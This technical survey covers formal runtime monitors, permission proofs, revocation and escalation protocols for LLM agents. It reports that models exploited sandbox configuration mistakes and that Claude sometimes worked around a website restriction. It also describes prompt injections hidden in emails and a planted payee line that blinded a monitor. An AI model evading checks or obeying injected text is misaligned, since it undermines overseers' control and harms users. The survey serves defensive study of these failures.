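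The paper's refund example uses the strong "until", which requires an approval to occur. A session in which a customer only asked about a delivery would therefore end as a violation. The same problem arises in translating the train's brake rule. The paper's appendix uses the weak form.

Each contract specifies what happens to a forbidden call. The monitor can block it, redirect it to a safe alternative, or escalate it to a person, and it tells the model which contract was involved and what to do next. Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service procedures in seven fields, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

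| Method | Success on permitted tasks | Correct refusal of forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| model alone | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, correct refusals fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with contracts. The contracts didn't make up for the model's lower ability on permitted tasks, where success fell from 90% to 68%.

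Another test replayed recorded attacks in which somebody had hidden instructions in an email or a web page that the agent read. For GPT-4o, contracts reduced the attacks' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. The contracts took their list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own answers, an advantage that few real deployments would have. Across the 22 models in the test, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some made the agent write something harmful in its reply, which a monitor of tool calls can't prevent.

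Xiao and colleagues also used their contracts to score recorded customer-service sessions, and the results show how much a conformance score depends on which rules are included. Claude 3.7 got the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. When all four attempts also had to follow every rule, the figure was zero. Nearly all of its successful sessions broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figure rose to between 19% and 59%.

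### MENTOR's map of permitted next steps

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that covers obligations as well as prohibitions. One example is a company's travel manual, which requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights of less than 500 km. The manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

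An LLM translates the manual into temporal formulas about the order of calls and separate constraints on their arguments. A program then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment chooses the results, and marks which calls at each position are unsafe and which make progress towards an unfinished duty. These steps happen once per manual. During a task, another LLM converts free text, such as the traveller's request, into events that the monitor can use.

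Suppose the agent starts by booking a train from Toronto to Chicago. MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule it breaks, and suggests a distance check for the same two cities. The check returns 700 km, so flights are allowed. If the agent then requests business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR uses a solver to find permitted values and suggests the same flight in economy. It also blocks the call to end the session if the booking is unfinished.

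The game could in principle give a stronger guarantee than Agent-C's check. Suppose every cancelled order must later receive a refund, and every refund needs a supervisor's approval. Agent-C would allow the cancellation because some continuation includes an approval, although the supervisor might refuse. ATL was designed to express this difference between an outcome being possible and an agent being able to guarantee it. A strict game would treat the supervisor as an opponent and require the approval before the cancellation. Anand and colleagues present their game as protection against uncertain results, but they also use the weaker condition when they define a safe call as one after which a compliant trace still exists.

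The table compares MENTOR with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and Progent by the share of runs in which the model Qwen3-8B succeeded in each of four fields. Progent checks each call against permissions that an LLM updates as the task proceeds. "Sneaky Sasquatch" includes tasks about treating patients.

| Guard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
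| AgentSpec | 71% | 54% | 47% | 51% |
| Progent | 66% | 45% | 33% | 45% |
| DynaGuard | 34% | 47% | 31% | 37% |
| MENTOR, advice as text | 80% | 78% | 53% | 75% |
| MENTOR, control of tokens | 70% | 68% | 57% | 70% |

AgentSpec outperformed MENTOR in a few cases, such as the Operations tasks with the larger Qwen3.6 model (84% against 79%). The AgentSpec rules came from MENTOR's translation process, so this was a fairly strong version of AgentSpec.

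These figures are far below 100% partly because the agent also has to finish the task and because the benchmark's own evaluator decides whether a run complied, so an error in MENTOR's formulas can count against it. A stricter measure counts a task only if all five runs succeed. MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's score on this measure from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on retail tasks only from 23% to 26%.

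No test compares Agent-C, ContrAgent and MENTOR directly. Anand and colleagues left out Agent-C because they believed its code was unavailable, although Kamath and colleagues' paper links to the code. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two other designs: CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's whole plan before the first call, and VIGIL, which also tracks how values pass from one call to another. Checking the whole plan could reveal a dead end before the agent has changed anything, but the agent may need a new plan once it sees the results of its calls.

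### When blocking stops the work

A monitor that only blocks calls can stop an agent from breaking a rule without helping it complete the task correctly. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, the traveller wanted business class on a short flight, but the manual allowed only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 of the runs the agent never booked a flight.

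In a worse case, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row on an airline task, including harmless searches, because it wrongly treated each one as requiring the customer's confirmation. The agent repeated the same three calls until it ran out of steps. DynaGuard's input includes the calls that ran but not those it has already blocked, so it gave much the same explanation each time.

Guided repair returns a specific call that the rules allow, usually a missing earlier step or the same call with a different argument. Its success depends on the model following the suggestion. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check an inventory before giving a patient some food. MENTOR blocked the call to give the food and suggested the inventory check, but the model made other calls, tried again to give the food, and never treated the patient.

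MENTOR solved this by controlling the tokens. It set a token's probability to zero if the token could lead only to forbidden tool names, and raised the probability of tokens that led to a useful call. The increase grew with each step the model went without making that call. Llama 3.1 then checked the inventory, found cheese, and gave it to the patient. This version needs access to the model's probabilities, and engineers have to adapt it to each model's format for tool calls.

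Anand and colleagues call the extra time negligible, which is roughly true per call but not per task. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B proposed an average of 3.7 calls per task without a guard, 6.2 with MENTOR's text advice and 12.4 with token control. Multiplying by the average time per call gives about 59, 81 and 183 seconds. Some of the additional calls are useful steps that the unguarded agent skipped. MENTOR stops enforcing unfinished duties after a set number of calls, 25 in these tests, so that an agent that can't complete a task can stop. This limits its guarantee about duties but not its guarantee about forbidden calls.

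Repairing a tool call by changing an argument can change the decision itself, whereas suggesting an identity check before a refund leaves the refund decision unchanged. A solver repairing an unapproved $250 refund could propose $100, which satisfies the formula even if the shop owes the customer $250. The traveller who asked for business class might prefer to cancel the trip or explain why it is urgent rather than accept a changed booking. A designer can let the software add missing steps on its own, but a change to what somebody asked for should go to the person with authority over that decision.

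## Turning written policies and tool calls into checkable statements

A monitor checks events against a formula. A person or a language model translates the written policy into that formula, and software translates each tool call into the true-or-false statements the formula uses. Agent-C's proof doesn't cover either translation, so if one is wrong, the agent can break the policy even though the proof is valid.

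### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose a company's policy is "get approval before sending external messages". At least three formulas fit this policy. As before, O means "once" and S means "since". Y means "in the previous step".

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Session approval: one approval covers every later message. | G (send → O approve) |
| Fresh approval: each message needs an approval that came after the previous message. | G (send → Y (¬send S approve)) |
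| Matching approval: somebody has approved this particular message. | ∀m G (send(m) → O approve(m)) |

Three short traces separate them. A and B are different external messages.

| Trace | Session approval | Fresh approval | Matching approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve A, send A, send B | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| approve A, send B | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| approve A, approve B, send A, send B | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

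Session approval is the weakest rule, since any trace that satisfies one of the others also satisfies it. Fresh approval lets a manipulated agent get a harmless message approved and then send a different one. Matching approval prevents that, but it lets the agent send an approved message repeatedly. Requiring both would prevent both problems, but a supervisor could no longer approve a batch of messages in advance.

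Formulas that look different can also mean the same thing. For example, exactly the same traces satisfy ¬send W approve and G (send → O approve), where W is the weak form of "until".

The written policy for the online shop in Agent-C's tests required the agent to confirm the user's identity "by email or name+zip" before any task. The order-lookup rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it accepts only the email lookup, so an agent that looked up an order after identifying the customer by name and zip code would follow this instruction but violate the rule. The rule also checks who owns the order, a sensible addition that somebody had to think of because the instruction doesn't mention it.

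### Mistakes by people and by language models

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study of how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, tested researchers and learners in four rounds over two years. Participants translated formulas into English and vice versa, and judged whether traces satisfied a formula. The study found several misconceptions with consequences for learners and tool designers.

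It is easy to leave out "always". Without it, the formula send → O approve applies only to the first step of a trace, while the session rule applies to every step. Specialists also miswrite rules. Kekatos and colleagues print a rule about bank transfers as G ∀p (transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known(p)), which literally requires the agent to pay every possible payee at every step. They meant G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known(p)), and their results match that version.

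Language models can draft formulas quickly. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six LLMs 15 requirements from software specification documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers judged the 450 formulas by hand. A single attempt was right between 63% of the time (GPT-5 mini) and 83% (GPT-5.2). The models did worst on two rules about who may do what:

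| Requirement | Single attempts that were right | Models that were right at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a failed connection until one of several stopping conditions occurs. | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Only the user who started a call may talk, and the others may only listen. | 27% | 3 of 6 |
| Manual override is allowed except under two conditions. | 17% | 2 of 6 |

A typical wrong formula for the override rule required that override be permitted when neither condition holds. It did not restrict override when at least one of them holds, so a system that always permitted override would satisfy it. A monitor built from this formula would never detect a forbidden override. For the rule about calls, many formulas covered only the person talking or only the listeners.

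The scoring may also be generous. Newcomb and Ochoa marked every formula for their first requirement as correct, but the example they show, (f ∨ ¬a) → X e, has no "always" operator, so it applies only at the first step. Unless the requirement was also limited to that step, the formula is too weak.

Automatic checks don't catch most errors of meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator that produced a well-formed formula in 93.7% of cases. In 86.2%, the formula also passed checks that some trace can satisfy it and that it isn't trivial. Only 27.8% of the outputs had the intended meaning, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were wrong. This test was harder than Newcomb and Ochoa's, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

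Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't remove ambiguity from the policy. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its formula is equivalent to the one the user intended. Suppose 60% of managers who write "get approval before sending external messages" mean matching approval and 40% mean fresh approval. A translator given only that sentence can be right at most 60% of the time. The paper rules out asking the user for clarification, which makes sense for a robot that must act immediately. A company writes its policy long before the agent acts, so there is time to ask the manager which one they meant.

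MENTOR's translation process uses example traces to find errors. One LLM translates the manual into formulas, and another invents traces and labels each one as compliant or not. A program then reports where the formulas and labels disagree, and the LLMs revise them until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Anand and colleagues say this provides some evidence that the formulas match the manual but doesn't prove it. If both LLMs misread the manual in the same way, the formulas and labels will agree and the program won't detect the error.

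The policy's owner can settle such cases without reading any logic. For the rule about messages, the owner only has to say which of the three traces the company would allow.

### Labelling events

Software can check some of the statements in a formula using only the tool call. For "a payment over 500 dollars", it reads the amount and currency and compares them with the limit. "Irreversible" is harder to check, because deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and the call doesn't show whether one does. "Harmful" and "within the user's intent" require judgement, usually from a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories and sometimes gets them wrong.

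Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such classifier, which looks for attempts by a model to escape a testing environment or probe it aggressively. When it flags one, the system blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An engineer could prove that this response always follows a flag, but only testing can show how many attempts the classifier recognises.

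Suppose a monitor is perfect but its labeller misses 2% of the events that a rule forbids, with each miss independent of the others:

- Share of forbidden calls stopped: 0.98 × 1 = 98%
- Chance that at least one of 100 forbidden calls gets through: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Improving the monitor would not change these figures. They are also optimistic if someone is attacking the system, because an attacker who finds a wording that the labeller misses can reuse it.

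Some labelling errors affect more than one call. If the labeller wrongly records an approval, the session rule allows every later message. If it misses a real approval, the monitor blocks messages the policy permits.

### Replaying recorded attacks

In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues reported how well a formal monitor detects attacks in existing benchmarks. They replayed recorded runs instead of running an agent, so the study shows which calls the monitor would flag but not how an agent would react to being blocked.

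They used a program called MonPoly, which checks formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" here means that a formula can refer to data, such as every payee p, and "metric" means that it can include time limits. Each of their five general rules requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- disabling a protection
- making a payment
- sending data to others
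- operating a device or changing settings

The recordings came from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC's attacks are chains of calls that each look harmless. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe records, and many of the unsafe ones involve only harmful text.

| Recordings | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
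|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks (GPT-4o) | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| AgentDojo, banking tasks only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | none in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

Four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. The weak results therefore come from the rules and the recordings, not from errors in checking the formulas.

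The main problem was that the recordings contained almost no approvals. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so nobody can approve what the agent later proposes. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would do the same. They suggest using the general rules to select runs for human review rather than to block them, because blocking nearly three in ten harmless runs would be impractical.

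Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, the source of Agent-C's shop and airline tasks, where the agent must ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it couldn't show how well the rules detect them.

Labelling errors also lowered detection. The software classified each tool by searching its name for certain strings, and it treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. The same letters occur in "Slack", a workplace messaging service. When an agent added someone to Slack or removed them, the monitor recorded an approval and ignored every risky action for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

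Kekatos and colleagues then compared their corrected labels with labels that people had assigned to 54 tools. The software had missed 16% of the human labels. With the same formulas and recordings, using the human labels for those tools raised AgentDojo detection from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised the share of harmless runs flagged from 29.3% to 43.9%.

### Records that an attacker can change

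A rule that uses more of an agent's history can distinguish runs that contain the same calls. In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in those transactions, while in the attack it goes to an account that appears only in an email.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the payee doesn't appear in earlier account data. On banking tasks, this reduced the share of harmless runs that were flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70%. A similar rule for email recipients produced a smaller improvement.

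The monitor recognised known payees by the format of the text, which an attacker can copy. When the researchers planted one line that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary payee, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the 403 attacks it had caught. For email recipients, it stopped flagging 99% of 203 attacks. The planted line worked directly on the monitor, so it didn't need to influence the language model.

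The researchers then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked against this version. The two versions gave identical results on the original recordings, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, so a test without an attack on the record would not show which one resists planted lines. The new version still fails if an attacker controls the lookup tool or can forge a lookup.

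Approvals need similar protection, such as a link to the exact payee and amount, but Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test this because the recordings don't contain such links.

### Rules that need a clock, a count or data

Plain temporal logic doesn't measure the time between events, so it can't express a rate limit such as "no more than two uses of a device in six hours". If every step lasted exactly one minute, a designer could list every forbidden combination in a very long formula, but tool calls don't arrive at regular intervals.

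The rule takes one line in MonPoly's language, which can also count events. None of the three benchmarks records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules on short logs they had written. MonPoly flagged the third use of a device within six hours but did not flag uses further apart. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, it accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These tests show that the language can express such rules, but they don't measure how well the rules would detect attacks.

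Linear temporal logic also cannot express some rules about order. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) cites Kamp's 1968 result that the logic can express only the properties that can be stated by comparing positions in a sequence and using "every" and "some". This excludes "every second refund needs a review", because the formula would have to track whether the number of refunds so far is odd or even. A monitor could enforce the rule with one yes-or-no variable that changes at each refund.

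Plain temporal logic uses a fixed list of true-or-false statements, but a travel agent may have to handle any pair of cities. MENTOR therefore tracks each route separately. Otherwise, once one route was found too short for a flight, the monitor would forbid flights on every route.

### Channels outside the monitor

A monitor governs only the actions that pass through it. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor. Suppose a company monitors an agent's email tool, but the agent can also run programs or edit a document shared with a customer. If the agent can send a message outside the company in either of these ways, it can break the message policy while the monitor's trace shows no violation.

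The single arbiter for an aircraft had the same weakness, so the actuators had to accept commands only from the recorded holder. For an agent, the company can keep the email password in the monitor and have the mail server reject messages from anywhere else. The company can also compare the server's log with the monitor's record. A message that appears only in the server's log was sent through a channel that the monitor doesn't cover.

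Such gaps can come from ordinary configuration mistakes. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models run inside its sandbox, which is meant to isolate them from other systems. It found no case in which a model broke through the boundary, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these compromised a system outside the sandbox.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude sometimes worked around a restriction on a real website instead of stopping, although the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

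A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will stop trying after a monitor blocks a call. If an unmonitored channel leads to the same result, the agent may use that instead. Ending the whole task, as Anthropic's classifier system does, prevents the agent from trying again within that task, but a false alarm then also ends legitimate work.

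## Tracing and revoking permissions given to LLM agents

A monitor that sees every tool call must still determine whose authority each call uses. The rule that a machine may act only with an unrevoked grant treats the grant as a single event, but an agent may get its task from another agent, which got it from a person who may not have had the authority to delegate it. A permission proof establishes that an action traces back through valid delegations to a person who had the authority for it.

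In access control, a principal is a person or program that can request an action. A resource is something the action affects, such as a file or a bank account, and a scope is the range of resources or actions that a permission covers. A principal can't delegate more permission than it has. For example, an employee with read-only access to a folder can let an agent read one file in it, but can't let the agent edit that file.

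The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) sorts recent work into writing policies, managing identity and delegation, checking actions, and controlling where information goes after an agent has read it. Zhou and Zhang argue that restrictions can be lost between parts of a system even when each part enforces its own rules correctly. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail without specifying the content or recipient. A mail service that correctly checks this credential would also deliver the summary to Bob.

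### Three conditions for every action

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to an organisation's existing permission rules. They store permissions as a graph, with links for facts such as "Alice may view this folder" or "Alice delegates to Planner". In their main example, a developer called Alice delegates to a coordinating agent, Planner, until midnight. Planner then delegates to another agent, DocReader, which tries to open a design document. The check succeeds if three conditions hold:

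| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| A person has the permission. | Alice may view the folder that contains the document. |
| A valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent. | Alice delegated to Planner, Planner delegated to DocReader, and neither delegation has expired. |
| The agent has an active session that covers the resource. | DocReader is running in a session for Alice's department, which owns the folder. |

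Ibrahim and Li proved that every authorised agent action meets all three conditions. They show in one lemma that adding agents doesn't change what any person may do, because the new rules delete nothing and grant access only to agents. In another, they show that if an agent is in the set of delegates for a permission, some person at the start of its delegation chain has that permission. They prove this by following the links outward from the people who have the permission, then extend the result to nested folders.

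The main theorem combines these results. Agents and people are separate types in the graph, so an agent can't gain access through the rules for people. An agent with access must have gained it through the new rules, which require both a delegation chain and a session. Therefore, if a link is removed or expires, the next check fails unless another valid chain and session remain.

Suppose the design document contains a hidden instruction to push the team's code to production. The instruction may influence what DocReader writes, but it doesn't add a link to the graph. Ibrahim and Li write that the system would refuse the push because DocReader's delegation covers only reading. However, the rules in their paper use the same delegation links for every permission. If Alice may change the code and DocReader's session covers it, the three conditions also hold for the push. A designer can prevent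 this by adding a condition to DocReader's link that holds only for reading, or by keeping the code outside the scope of its session.

The theorem also limits a sub-agent only to what the person may do, so a sub-agent can have more permissions than the agent that delegated to it. Conditions on links accumulate along a chain, so DocReader's access can't outlast Alice's midnight deadline. But the check uses only the requesting agent's session, so DocReader's session could cover the whole department even if Planner's covers only one project. Ibrahim and Li leave a general treatment of narrowing scopes to future work.

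The person the theorem identifies as the source of a permission may not be the person the agent is working for. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to an agent called Planner, and Bob asks it for a file that only Alice may read. The check can approve the request based on Alice's chain of delegation, even though the request came from Bob. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. To prevent it, each request would have to name the person behind the task, and the check would have to consider only that person's chains.

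The checks are fast enough for ordinary use. In the largest test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored links, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. But a valid chain identifies an agent only by its registered name. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn that somebody could register an agent and later swap the model behind it. They propose detecting this by comparing the agent's behaviour with its registered profile.

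### Two sub-agents and one budget

Suppose a manager who may spend $10,000 a month lets an assistant agent spend $1,000 of it on furniture. The assistant delegates to two buying agents, A and B, with a limit of $800 each. Each delegated limit is lower than the delegator's own.

| Purchase | A's total | B's total | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys chairs for $700. | $700 | $0 | $700 |
| B buys desks for $600. | $700 | $600 | **$1,300** |

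Both purchases can meet all three of Ibrahim and Li's conditions, and both agents stay within their own limits, but the assistant's budget is overspent by $300. Ibrahim and Li's theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies to one action at a time, and their rules have no general way to count.

Giving each buying agent $500 would keep the total within the limit, but it would block the $700 purchase even if the other agent had spent nothing. A shared total is more flexible, but the system has to check the remaining budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could approve both purchases against the full $1,000 before deducting either. Once it reserves $700 for A's purchase, only $300 remains, so it refuses B's.

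Zhou and Zhang make the same point about two agents that may buy only one item between them. They also describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session and its budgets. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

Timeouts make the total harder to track. If A's $700 request times out, the shop may still have accepted the order. Releasing the reservation could let B overspend the budget, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the unresolved request and asking the shop whether it accepted the order.

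Conventional software often gives each order an identifier so that the shop can recognise a repeat. An LLM agent might respond to the timeout by splitting the order or trying another shop, so the identifier would no longer match. The shared budget would still limit total spending, but the company could buy the chairs twice.

### Checking authority when the payment is made

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a payment protocol from the company ChainIT. The protocol reserves money and checks authority again just before payment. The paper contains no proofs or test results.

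In its example, a finance director called Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorizes an agent to pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent may not delegate this authority. When $5,000 of the monthly limit remains, two requests for $4,000 each arrive at the same moment. The system processes them one after the other, so one reserves the money and the other fails.

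After the reservation and any human approval, the system rechecks the policy and the status of the grant. It then issues a single-use credential for one exact payment. The payment service must confirm ten conditions before it proceeds, including valid authority, a reservation, the required approvals and an unused credential.

The credential contains a digest, a short code calculated from details such as the amount and the recipient's account. Changing the account after approval changes the digest, so the earlier approval no longer applies. This is a strict version of the matching approval rule for messages.

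A valid signature shows that a grant was genuine when Jane made it, but not that it is still in force. The protocol therefore needs a recent record of which grants people have revoked. It accepts a stored record only if

current time − time of the record ≤ the smaller of two limits,

where one limit depends on the payment's risk and the other comes from the organisation's policy. Suppose the limits are ten minutes and five minutes. If Jane revokes the grant one minute after the system made the record, the agent could still make payments for another four minutes. For high-risk payments, such as those to a new recipient, the protocol requires a live check instead. Blackburn and colleagues list the exposure from stored records among the risks that remain.

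### Withdrawing authority from work in progress

The effect of revoking a permission depends on how far the agent's action has gone. Zhou and Zhang explain that revocation can block future reads of a data source, but that copies the agent has already made need separate controls. Stopping a submitted request requires cooperation from the service that received it. Nobody can recall information that has already reached a recipient.

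*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its program exit. But the message is still in the queue, so another worker can use it to turn the reservation into a completed action.

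Their protocol withdraws authority in two stages. A central record first retires the grant, after which nobody can delegate or extend authority under it. Each service that can carry out an action then installs a fence, meaning that it rejects any later request that relies on the retired grant. The result for each action depends on when the service accepts it:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The service accepted the action before the withdrawal but hasn't finished it. | The action may finish, and the service must record it. |
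| A queued action reaches the service after the withdrawal but before the fence. | The service may still accept it, and must record it if so. |
| A queued action reaches the service after the fence. | The service rejects it. |
| An agent tries to delegate under the grant after the withdrawal. | The central record refuses the delegation. |

Each service checks the order of events in its own log to determine whether an action came before its fence. The protocol therefore doesn't need synchronised clocks, unlike a handover at an agreed time.

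Zhu and Wang call the final condition quiescence. It means no registered service will accept another action under the retired grant, and the services have accounted for every relevant action they accepted before their fences. The agent may still be running at that point, and its earlier actions may not have been reversed.

To establish quiescence, the protocol gives every message a unique identity, fixes the list of messages at the moment of withdrawal, and requires a final outcome for each one. Checking only whether each service has pending work would miss messages still in transit between services.

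A verifier then returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence, and a timeout never counts as success. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still open, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory.

Some work has more than one source of authority. Suppose two managers have authorised the same agent, and one withdraws. If either manager's authority is sufficient, the agent may continue after a new check that explicitly switches the work to the other manager's current grant. If the work needs both managers, it can't continue. Recording which grant each piece of work relies on prevents an agent from continuing under withdrawn authority.

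### What the quiescence proof assumes

Zhu and Wang proved that if the verifier issues a certificate of quiescence, the condition really holds. The proof assumes that:

- the list of services and channels includes every route by which the agent could act under the grant
- each service enforces its fence and correctly orders it among the actions it accepts
- every piece of work records the grants it relies on
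- every message between services has exactly one recorded outcome
- the records are authentic and survive crashes

The assumption about routes is the hardest to check because it requires complete mediation, as a monitor of tool calls does. If someone overlooked a way the agent can send payments, the certificate can be wrong.

The proof also sets no limit on how long revocation takes. A service could be unreachable for a week and might keep accepting queued actions until it installed its fence. Further assumptions, such as that every service eventually responds, guarantee that a certificate eventually arrives. This is only a liveness property, so a manager who withdraws a grant during an emergency still doesn't know how long the withdrawal will take.

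The tests consisted of 17 cases on a local system, with no real outside services. Seven of them compared what happened to an action that was already under way when somebody tried to stop it:

| Control | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acknowledged a cancellation. | 2 | accepted in both |
| The central record retired the grant, but the service had no fence. | 1 | accepted |
| The central record retired the grant, and the service had a fence. | 2 | rejected in both |
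| As above, but after a restart or with an outdated copy of the records. | 2 | rejected in both |

The first five cases used the same sequence of events, which is good evidence that the fence caused the difference in their results. They don't show that commercial services offer such fences. If a service provides neither a fence nor another reliable way to show that the authority has ended, the verdict would remain "indeterminate".

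### Authorised but wrong

The main objection to permission proofs is that an authorised action can still be wrong. Suppose Jane's agent pays an approved vendor $3,800 for cloud storage that her company no longer needs. The chain of permissions leads back to Jane, the grant is current and the money is available, so every check passes. The grant names a permitted purpose, but software can only compare it with the purpose stated for the payment, and can't check whether the company still needs the storage.

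Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that small misunderstandings can spread quickly down a long delegation chain if each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to check them. This could catch mistakes that permissions miss, but it relies on the model's judgement, and formal checks were meant to avoid that reliance.

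The usual reply is that narrow, task-specific grants reduce the harm. With all of Jane's authority, the agent could make a single mistaken payment of up to $25,000 without a second approver. Its actual grant lets it spend at most $25,000 a month, and only with approved cloud-service vendors. If Jane instead authorised one payment of $3,800 for one invoice, the agent could waste at most that amount.

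Zhou and Zhang add that narrowing an agent's permissions should begin when it chooses a plan. In their example, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on a local computer, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission the agent requests for it, even though the task could be done with fewer. They propose that the agent choose a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions it already has. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific extension.

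An agent often can't tell which permissions it needs until it has explored its environment. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest authorising a limited exploration first and the chosen plan afterwards. To avoid constant requests for approval, they would let one approval cover several tool calls that carry out the same decision.

The reply is sound, but none of these works measures how much harm narrow grants prevent in practice. A narrow grant also doesn't make mistakes within its scope less likely, and it limits damage only through what it restricts, such as money or recipients. An agent allowed to send one email to one customer could still use it to promise a $50,000 refund.

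## Escalating decisions from an LLM agent to a person

Even under a narrow grant, an agent can use its one permitted email to promise a $50,000 refund, but a person who reads the email before it goes out can stop it. In an escalation, the surrounding software holds the agent's action and sends the decision to someone with higher authority. The agent must not be able to act while it waits, change the action after getting an answer, or use the same answer twice. A designer can guarantee this by treating each escalation as a small protocol with fixed states.

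### The states of a request

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| proposed | The agent has written a tool call, and the software is working out whether a person must decide. | pending, or approved if a written policy already allows the call |
| pending | A person has the request but hasn't answered. | approved, refused, expired |
| approved | The call may run once. | executed, refused (if the person withdraws the approval), expired |
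| refused | The call may not run. | none |
| expired | Time ran out before an answer, or before the agent used the approval. | none |
| executed | The software has started the call. | none |

In the formulas below, i is the request's number and c is the exact tool call with all its arguments. As before, O means "once", Y "in the previous step" and S "since".

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nothing runs while its request is pending. | ∀i G (execute(i) → (¬(refuse(i) ∨ expire(i)) S approve(i))) |
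| The call that runs is the one the person approved. | ∀i ∀c G (execute(i, c) → O approve(i, c)) |
| Each approval works once. | ∀i G (execute(i) → ¬Y O execute(i)) |
| Every request has a result by the deadline. | ∀i G (submit(i) → F≤T (approve(i) ∨ refuse(i) ∨ expire(i))) |

All four are safety properties. The software can enforce the first three by not running the call. It can also enforce the deadline, because it can mark a request as expired without human input, much as an automated car can begin to stop without its driver.

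The first formula wrongly lets a call run if a supervisor clicks "approve" an hour after the request expired, because no refusal or expiry has happened since the approval. The software therefore has to reject answers to closed requests: ∀i G (approve(i) → ¬O (refuse(i) ∨ expire(i))). This rule also excludes an approval that arrives in the same step as the expiry.

A designer must also decide when an approval counts as used. Marking it as used when the call starts prevents a double payment after a timeout, but the person then has to answer again if the call actually failed.

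An approved call can have a different effect by the time it runs, even if the call itself stays the same. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of a folder of old reports, and a colleague then moves a current contract into it. The call would now delete the contract too. Including the folder's version number in the approval would catch the change.

### Two designs from 2026

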